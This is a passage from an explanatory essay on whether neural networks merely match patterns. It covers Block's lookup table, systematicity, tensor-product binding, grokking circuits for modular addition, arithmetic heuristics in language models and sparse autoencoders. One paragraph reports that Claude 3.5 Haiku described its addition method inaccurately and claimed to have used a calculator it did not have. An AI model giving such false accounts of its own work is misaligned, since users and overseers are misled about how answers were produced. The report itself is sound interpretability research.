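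Counting tokens avoids the arbitrary assumption. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible texts of three tokens. To store an answer for each one, a model with a trillion weights would have to fit 125 answers into each weight, but a 16-bit weight has room for the name of only about one token. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the model gives probabilities for the next token after every one of them.

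The count rules out a complete table, but a network could still have memorised many replies and use simple tricks for the rest. Block suggested such a hybrid. His example of the tricks was ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist by searching for keywords. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it replies with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no keyword and has no earlier remark to return to, it uses a stock reply. These heuristics work on many sentences that Weizenbaum never saw, and Block reports that they were remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations.

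### The statistical-imitation view

Beckmann and Queloz describe a deflationary view on which language models are huge n-gram models. An n-gram model counts sequences of *n* words, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a", and uses the counts to predict the next word. On this view, a language model adds at most some heuristics based on shallow correlations. As a source of the view, Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2021 paper in which Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". That paper was about models much weaker than today's.

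The view still has defenders, especially in linguistics, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer several of them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" on the grounds that the models are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas the human mind generates hierarchical structures. Murphy and colleagues accept that language models capture some statistical regularities of text but deny that they infer grammar as people do.

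Futrell and Mahowald think many such objections rest on the same reasoning: language models can't capture the rich structure of language because they learn from the statistics of strings, and linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's work in 1957 that simple string statistics can't capture this structure. But what a system learns from doesn't limit what it can represent. Children learn to speak from sounds, and we don't conclude that they represent only sounds.

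Forming questions is a good test. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A heuristic that moves the first auxiliary verb works for most short sentences but turns this one into "Can the dog that bark will run?" Networks can learn either kind of solution from the same training data. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks in a 2018 experiment learned a heuristic based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

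Some sceptics ask instead whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that they do, and that this requires no mind, intention or understanding in the chatbot. If they are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a true sentence of English even when a chatbot outputs it. In that case, meaningful output is not evidence about how a model works, since Block's table would also produce it.

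Beckmann and Queloz reply to the deflationary view that a single model can combine mechanisms from several levels. They accept that language models memorise passages word for word, learn n-gram statistics and use shallow heuristics. They add three higher levels, each of which they link to a kind of understanding:

- *Conceptual*: the model has a feature that unifies different appearances of the same thing. For instance, researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes.
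- *State of the world*: the model connects features to represent particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled*: the model has a compact circuit that covers many facts, and no longer needs to memorise them one by one.

The eye feature is hard to explain by word sequences alone, because a colon and the word "eye" have little in common as strings. Similarity explains it better, provided that the network has learned to compare what the inputs are about. Whether any of these levels counts as understanding depends on Beckmann and Queloz's assumption that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects connect. A critic who thinks understanding requires conscious experience would reject that assumption but could still accept the account of the mechanisms.

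Their reply also means that critics can no longer judge a whole model from evidence that it memorises some answers. If a model uses memorised text for a famous quotation and a circuit for another task, "it only matches patterns" can be true of it on the first task and false on the second.

### Whether thoughts have reusable parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that networks of the usual kind lack something essential to thought. They start from the fact that related abilities come together. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this *systematicity*. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn one of these sentences without knowing how to say the other. The phrase book resembles the list in Davies's two theories of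 a small language.

They argue that thought is systematic too. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They say the best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. Ordinary computers work this way, because a stored expression for "A and B" contains the expression for "A", and the machine can copy it out. In a simple network, a unit for "A and B" may switch on a unit for "A", but neither unit is part of the other.

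Spreading each representation over many units doesn't solve the problem. A pattern over a thousand units has a thousand parts, but those parts may not mean anything. Representing a thought as a set of features doesn't help either, because the set doesn't record which features belong together. Suppose the features for "John loves Mary" are "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object". If someone also thinks that Bill hates Sally, the combined set is the same as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". This is the binding problem that arose for coloured shapes. A separate feature for every combination would avoid it, but a network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

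*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought. If they explain it by building a language-like system of symbols out of units, they merely implement the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn already held.

### Binding words to roles with numbers

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) presented a method that grew out of a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each word has a vector, called a *filler*, and each position in the sentence has another, called a *role*. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives their *tensor product*. The network then adds the tensor products for all the words in the sentence.

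Suppose the fillers are (1, 2) for John and (3, 1) for the girl, and the roles are (0.6, 0.8) for the one who loves and (0.8, −0.6) for the one who is loved. To keep the example small, we can leave out the verb. Each binding then needs 2 × 2 = 4 units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The girl is loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
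| Sum: "John loves the girl" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| For comparison: "The girl loves John" | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

If the network had simply added the two fillers, both sentences would have given (4, 3). Including the roles gives the sentences different patterns, so a later layer can recover who loves whom. It multiplies units 1 and 2 by the two numbers in the role for the one who loves and adds the results, then does the same with units 3 and 4. For "John loves the girl", this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is the filler for John. The same weights applied to "The girl loves John" give (3, 1), the filler for the girl.

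Every unit helps to represent both people, so the code is distributed. Each filler can still be recovered without error because the vectors for the two roles are at right angles. The code also extends to new cases. If a network has represented Mary only as someone who is loved, it can bind her filler to the role of the one who loves without new units, and the weights that extracted John from that role will also extract Mary.

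Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that Smolensky has only shown how to build symbols out of numbers. Smolensky agrees that symbolic descriptions of such a network can be useful, but he doesn't think the network should process the symbols by applying rules one after another, since that would make it as brittle as older symbolic programs. Argument B is weak whoever is right, because tensor products need only multiplication and addition, so a system that works by fixed arithmetic isn't limited to the equivalent of a phrase book.

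The method shows that a network could have reusable parts, but not that it must. Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that systematicity is no accident, and a code that an engineer may choose doesn't explain why training should produce systematicity.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for this structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. They trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They then fitted a formula that binds each number to its position with a tensor product, adds up the results, and applies a linear transformation. When they replaced a network's activations with those from the formula, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

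They also gave language models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three models with 8 to 20 billion weights, the formula accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations at the full stop. For models that specialise in representing whole sentences, it accounted for over 90%. Probes built from the formula, without the usual training, did about as well as ordinary ones.

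The results for the small networks are strong evidence of filler-role structure, because the networks could use the substitute activations. The results for language models are more limited, because all the sentences had the same form and the researchers supplied the roles. A good fit shows that the subject, verb and object make roughly separate contributions to the total. It doesn't by itself show that a model represents "actor" the same way as a subject and as an object, because if the filler vectors are long enough, the formula can fit two unrelated patterns for the same word equally well. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires the same part to appear in both places.

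### Everyday reasoning in people and models

When a model solves one problem but fails another with the same structure, critics often take this as a sign of pattern matching. The inference assumes that people don't fail in this way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption on 142 people and 46 language models.

They wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Some required choosing an outcome, such as whether the soup gets warmer or colder after "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove." Others gave the outcome and required choosing a cause. The problems covered changes in objects, their positions, and directions such as left and north.

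People got 71% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. They did well when the soup was on the stove but often failed when it was on the table. They were also more accurate about directions when the landmark was far away. Anything north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around, but people scored 64% on such problems about distant things like cities and 58% on those about nearby things like paintings. In another set of problems, 79% realised that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised this about stew.

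The models made similar errors. Gemma 4 12B, whose answers were most like people's, was right 61% of the time, and its scores across problem types correlated with theirs at 0.89. Word frequencies did not fully explain the resemblance. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problems again, so their mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models at the attention *heads*, the parts of a transformer block that work in parallel and can each move different information. For each problem, they made some versions that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "south" for "north", and others that changed only the content, such as "mountain" for "painting". They patched each head's activations from the changed versions into the model's run on the original, and found which heads were more sensitive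 to abstract relations and which to content.

Studdiford and Lupyan found some attention heads that were sensitive to content and others that were sensitive to abstract relations. When they set the outputs of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's. Removing the heads sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than removing heads at random. The result was similar across 15 models. They conclude that models answer as people do because the models match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

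The behavioural results are convincing evidence of how much content matters, but weaker evidence of why it matters. A storyteller usually mentions that Ali turns on the stove because it affects the stew. Some people may therefore have assumed that Ali was heating the stew, which would be a reasonable reading of the story and not a failure to reason about heat. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

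The experiments on heads have a similar weakness. The main measure was how closely a model's answers follow people's, and people's answers vary with content. A head that does the same thing for paintings and mountains can't produce that variation, so the result is partly what we would expect from how the researchers sorted the heads. Removing content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more, which is better evidence, though the statistical support was weaker. But these heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, and the randomly chosen heads were not matched for layer.

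Similar errors make it more likely that people and the models use a similar mechanism, but they don't establish it, because nobody examined the mechanism in people. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less, and Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine these models' attention heads. They suspect that these models have learned abstractions better suited to the task and still match patterns, but they did not test this.

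If Studdiford and Lupyan are right about people, someone who infers "it doesn't reason" from "it matches patterns" must say the same about most everyday human reasoning, a conclusion they call dubious. The alternative is to accept that matching patterns can be a way of reasoning. Then, even if a critic is right that a network matches patterns, that is no objection to saying that it reasons.

A critic could respond that people can also step back, notice the mistake about the stew and apply a rule. Studdiford and Lupyan agree, but add that people often depend on diagrams or pen and paper when a task requires strict rules. The critic would then be contrasting systems that can only match patterns with systems that can also follow a general procedure. That is a better contrast, but the critic has to show that networks can't follow general procedures, and errors on everyday problems don't show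 this about networks any more than about people.

Studdiford and Lupyan also use "pattern matching" much more broadly than the statistical-imitation view does. They include the use of background knowledge "at various levels of abstraction", with responses that depend on the whole situation. Such a system could be very capable. They argue that pattern matching suits everyday problems better than an abstract model would, because the details of a real situation usually matter.

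### What a new proof rules out

A critic might expect any kind of pattern matching to fail when a problem requires something new. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart.

A line of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 such pairs. A fine grid gives more. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they are five steps apart in a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36. But the gains grow slowly as the grid grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

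The model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof, which takes only two older theorems as given.

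*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains where the proof's ideas came from. A grid point corresponds to a number of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these numbers with ones from larger number systems, which contain many more numbers of length 1. Mathematicians already knew how to construct these systems and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. One step also resembles a known argument about a different problem. One new idea was to let the size of the number system grow without limit, instead of keeping one system and refining the grid.

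Mathematicians who knew the proof described its originality differently. Arul Shankar, quoted by OpenAI, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both remarks can be true if a new combination of known methods can be ingenious.

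The proof rules out the simplest forms of pattern matching for this case. The model can't have looked it up, because nobody had written it. Nor was it copying someone else's moves, as Block's chess player does. Word-sequence statistics don't explain the proof either. Alon and colleagues say that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so the most common continuation of a text about it would have favored the wrong answer. And a program that only chose plausible next words would have been very unlikely to keep such a long argument correct.

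The model may still have relied on a more abstract similarity, by recognising that a problem about points in a plane resembled problems mathematicians had solved with large number systems. Its written reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look", which fits this explanation. It may also have used heuristics to choose what to try and more general procedures to check each step. The finished proof is compatible with all of these possibilities, and the written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what the weights computed.

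If "pattern matching" covers whatever the model did here, then a system that only matches patterns can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. Describing a network as a pattern matcher would then imply no obvious limit on what it can work out.

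## Procedures found inside trained networks

We can't tell from a correct proof which method produced it. For simpler tasks, researchers have examined the internals of trained networks to find out whether they contain a list of answers, a set of heuristics or a general procedure. The task they have studied most is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12.

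### Grokking

According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

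The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that keep reducing the error stay large. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never began to generalise. With enough training examples, there was no delay, and performance on old and new pairs improved together.

The finished network can't be a list of the training answers, because it gave correct answers for almost 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data. Nanda and colleagues had to examine its weights and activations to find out how it computed them.

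### Adding on a circle

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. With a modulus of 7, neighbouring numbers are 360° / 7 = 51.4° apart. The network also uses other circles, where neighbouring numbers are two, three or more times that angle apart. This multiple, *k*, is called the frequency. The number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = *k* × 360° / 7.

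The first layer turns *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles. The next layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle. Two standard formulas from trigonometry do this:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The formulas give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for 2. No separate step is needed to subtract 7, because nine steps around the circle end at the same place as two.

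Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score of *c* = sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
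| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When *c* = 2, *a* + *b* − *c* is 7, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so each cosine is 1. A wrong answer scores high at some frequencies and low at others. One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but with a modulus of 113 the runner-up would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

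### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the regular waves in its activations, since the waves could have been a by-product of some other method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from a formula that uses one frequency per unit, and accuracy did not change.

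They then used the same operation to follow the network through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network was only memorising, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was coming to rely on the circles. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

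The network had been building the new method for thousands of passes before the jump, although the jump looks sudden from outside. The circles probably replaced memorisation because they need smaller weights, which weight decay favours. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that other circuits have little effect on the error in this task.

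### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that very similar networks use a different one. The Clock multiplies values from one input by values from the other, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks, with a modulus of 59, in which attention was constant and so could not do this multiplication. These networks seemed to average the two inputs' points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

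With a modulus of 7, the average of 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 231°. The average of 1 and 1 lies at 51°, the opposite direction on the same line, and both pairs add up to 2. A network needs only absolute values to find the right line, and two units can compute these.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 3 and 6 also add up to 2, but they are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4. Near the centre the slices are narrow and easy to confuse. The formula for the scores includes this distance:

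Pizza score of *c* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The two methods therefore predict different scores, even when they give the same answer. In one network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. That network got only 33% of sums right with one circle but 91% with three, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

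Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and looked at all the hidden units of one frequency together. The inputs to these units formed the same disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

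Several of the same researchers had already proposed a more general description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that each frequency rules out some of the answers, and that the network picks the one that remains. In the table above, for example, the scores are positive for 1, 2 and 3 at the first frequency, for 2, 5 and 6 at the second, and for 0, 2 and 4 at the third. Only 2 has a positive score at all three. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly higher than the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

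This dispute is about how the network combines *a* and *b*, the part of its method that Nanda and colleagues never isolated. It doesn't affect their evidence that the network depends on a few frequencies. On either account, the network follows a general procedure, at least for the modulus it was trained on.

Not every network that solves the task uses circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones, met a strict test for circles. They did not work out how the rest worked. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but that regularity may partly reflect which networks researchers chose to analyse.

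The method also appears outside the original setting. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the trigonometric formulas in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that multiplication with a prime modulus has the same circular structure. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, or 6. A network that can add exponents on a circle of six positions can therefore multiply nonzero numbers modulo 7.

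### Heuristics in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, so it may not find such a tidy solution. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In Llama 3 8B, they used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and late feed-forward layers were enough for most of the model's performance on arithmetic.

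Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, and other units that respond to different patterns raise it further. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important units to a type of heuristic, such as one based on a range of answers or on a remainder after division.

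They tested this by switching off all the units of one heuristic type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The units therefore have different functions, and no single type is indispensable. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant heuristics were usually present but gave the right answer too little support.

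The heuristics also developed differently from the circles in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues tested copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different stages of training. The heuristics formed gradually and already accounted for most correct answers at the earliest stage tested. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and described a procedure much more like the Clock. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 27 and 47 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 because they end in the same digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

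To check that GPT-J uses this shape, researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix for a different number. At the best layer, this gave the new answer 86% as much support as that number's real activations did. A smooth curve with the same number of adjustable terms reached only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result was not just due to the helix's flexibility.

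In GPT-J, attention brings the two helices to the end of the text, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the middle layers use the Clock's formulas, but like Nanda and colleagues, they could not isolate that calculation. The evidence for the helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the Clock. Given what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in small networks, the model may well combine the two numbers in another way.

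### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. Suppose a unit's input from the circle with period 10 is cos(360° × (*a* + *b* − 8) / 10). That input is 1 when the sum ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and −1 when it ends in 3. Someone who examined only that unit would describe it as a heuristic for answers whose last digit is near 8. A unit that takes its input from the circle with period 100 could likewise look like a heuristic for a range of answers.

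Whether all this amounts to an algorithm is still disputed. Adding by columns correctly gives the right answer to every two-digit sum, but on the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 98%. Both did worse with larger numbers. The periodic representation covers all these sums systematically, but GPT-J's calculation is too noisy to be a reliable procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix explained less for multiplication by 1.5 and for division, where the models seem to rely on additional structure.

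Both studies used models that read a whole number as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time must also combine the digits, and it might add in a more familiar way. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they chose the heuristic types themselves, so these types might not match the divisions within the model.

### Two paths to one sum

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. They found that the model combines two methods to add numbers. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92 and another works out that its last digit is 5. Neither result determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

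Neither path needs to carry a 1, since the estimate already takes the size of both numbers into account. If Llama works similarly, this could explain why Sutter, Yao and colleagues found no genuine variable for the carry in it. Each path alone is a heuristic, but a system that always combined a good enough estimate with the right last digit would always give the right answer.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote out the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1. That explanation is common in its training text, but the researchers found a different procedure inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues report a similar mismatch for a problem that required the cosine of 23423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and its activations suggested a guess. But for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones.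 A model's account of how it got an answer can therefore be right, but it isn't good evidence about the mechanism unless someone checks it.

The same researchers also found a clear heuristic outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it cannot answer, and they are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore says "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

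This works well except when the model has learned a name but not the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually strong interventions to get some of these effects, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

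A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the law that an expert would expect. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed little further training to do this. But the formula that best fitted its answers did not resemble Newton's law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the transformer had learned heuristics specific to its task.

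It is easy to see how prediction can succeed without the law. If a planet moves around a circle at constant speed, and the star is at the centre, then

next position = 2 cos θ × present position − previous position

where θ is the angle the planet covers in each step. With steps of 60°, 2 cos θ is 1. A planet that was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87), which is correct. The formula works for any circular orbit and contains neither mass nor force.

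So the absence of Newton's law doesn't by itself show that a network has only heuristics. It could have a general procedure for calculating positions that doesn't involve forces. The change of formula between samples is better evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. But they drew that conclusion from how the network adapted to a new task, and didn't analyze the calculation it used for the old one.

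### What this means for premise B3

Grokking is a counterexample to B3, the premise that mechanical systems only match patterns. It is also an actual case of the same design first memorising sums and later working them out. Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised its examples after 1,400 passes, and after 14,000 it had a method that worked for nearly every pair. Only the values of its weights changed between the two stages, while its layers, its units and the kinds of arithmetic they performed stayed the same.

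The finished network computes a representation of *a* + *b*, then compares it with every possible answer and picks the best match. Someone could call the comparison pattern matching, but it depends on the calculation that comes before it.

The evidence from large language models is more mixed. Their arithmetic has systematic structure but isn't fully reliable, and the rule about familiar names is the kind of shortcut critics have in mind. For grammar, Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments that intervene on a model's activations and confirm that it represents sentence structure, though sometimes incorrectly. A critic may well be right that a model relies on shallow patterns for a particular task, but the claim needs evidence from the model's errors or its internal workings.

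## Attempts to divide trained networks into working parts

Researchers could examine all of a modular addition network because it is small and has only one task. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, and for most of them nobody knows in advance what the steps might be. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a more general approach: divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Much of the difficulty has been in dividing the network.

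### Units, attention heads and layers

A transformer's design already divides it into units, attention heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues explain why researchers have found each of these divisions unsatisfactory. Single units and attention heads often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and a whole layer does too many things to count as one part. The usual explanation for why units respond to unrelated things is superposition.

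Nick Cammarata, who helped trace the curve detectors in InceptionV1, disputed this in October 2026. A standard example of a mixed unit, from the same network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

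Cammarata then re-examined GPT-2 XL, in which an earlier project of his had interpreted only 1.7% of the units. Using newer AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning. For the more recent Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives his estimate as nearly 90%, apparently counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions.

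These figures depend on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata allows a unit's meaning to extend to related text, so that a unit for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. In the blog post *I Can See Everything*, thezvi adds that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

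Even a strict count would not fully show whether individual units are the working parts, because a unit may have one clear job when it is strongly active and still contribute to other calculations when it is weakly active. A network can also calculate something that no single unit represents, as when the small network that added three numbers represented *a* + *b* along a direction across two units. But if Cammarata is even roughly right, many working parts are individual units, and the case for Argument A is weaker than most researchers assumed.

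### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who doubted that units were the right parts began to look for directions instead. A *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features, is a network with two layers. The first turns a list of activations **h** into a much longer list of feature strengths **f**, most of them zero, and the second tries to rebuild **h** from them:

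**f** = ReLU(*E***h** + **b**)

rebuilt activations = *D***f**

Each column of *D* is the direction for one feature. Researchers record activations while the model reads a large amount of text, then set *E*, *D* and **b** by gradient descent to reduce

(distance between **h** and the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey and colleagues cite another feature that distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels did.

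The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. When researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. A larger set of features reduces the error, but with enough of them the autoencoder could have a separate feature for every input. It would then be a lookup table, and researchers could learn nothing from it about how the model treats different inputs alike.

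The penalty on feature strengths can also favour the wrong features. In the rotated code for red and square, a red square has activations of 0 and 1.41. The autoencoder can rebuild this from the direction for red and the direction for square, each with strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use a single feature for red squares, which points along the second unit, with strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the lower penalty makes training favour the combined feature, even though the network handles colour and shape separately.

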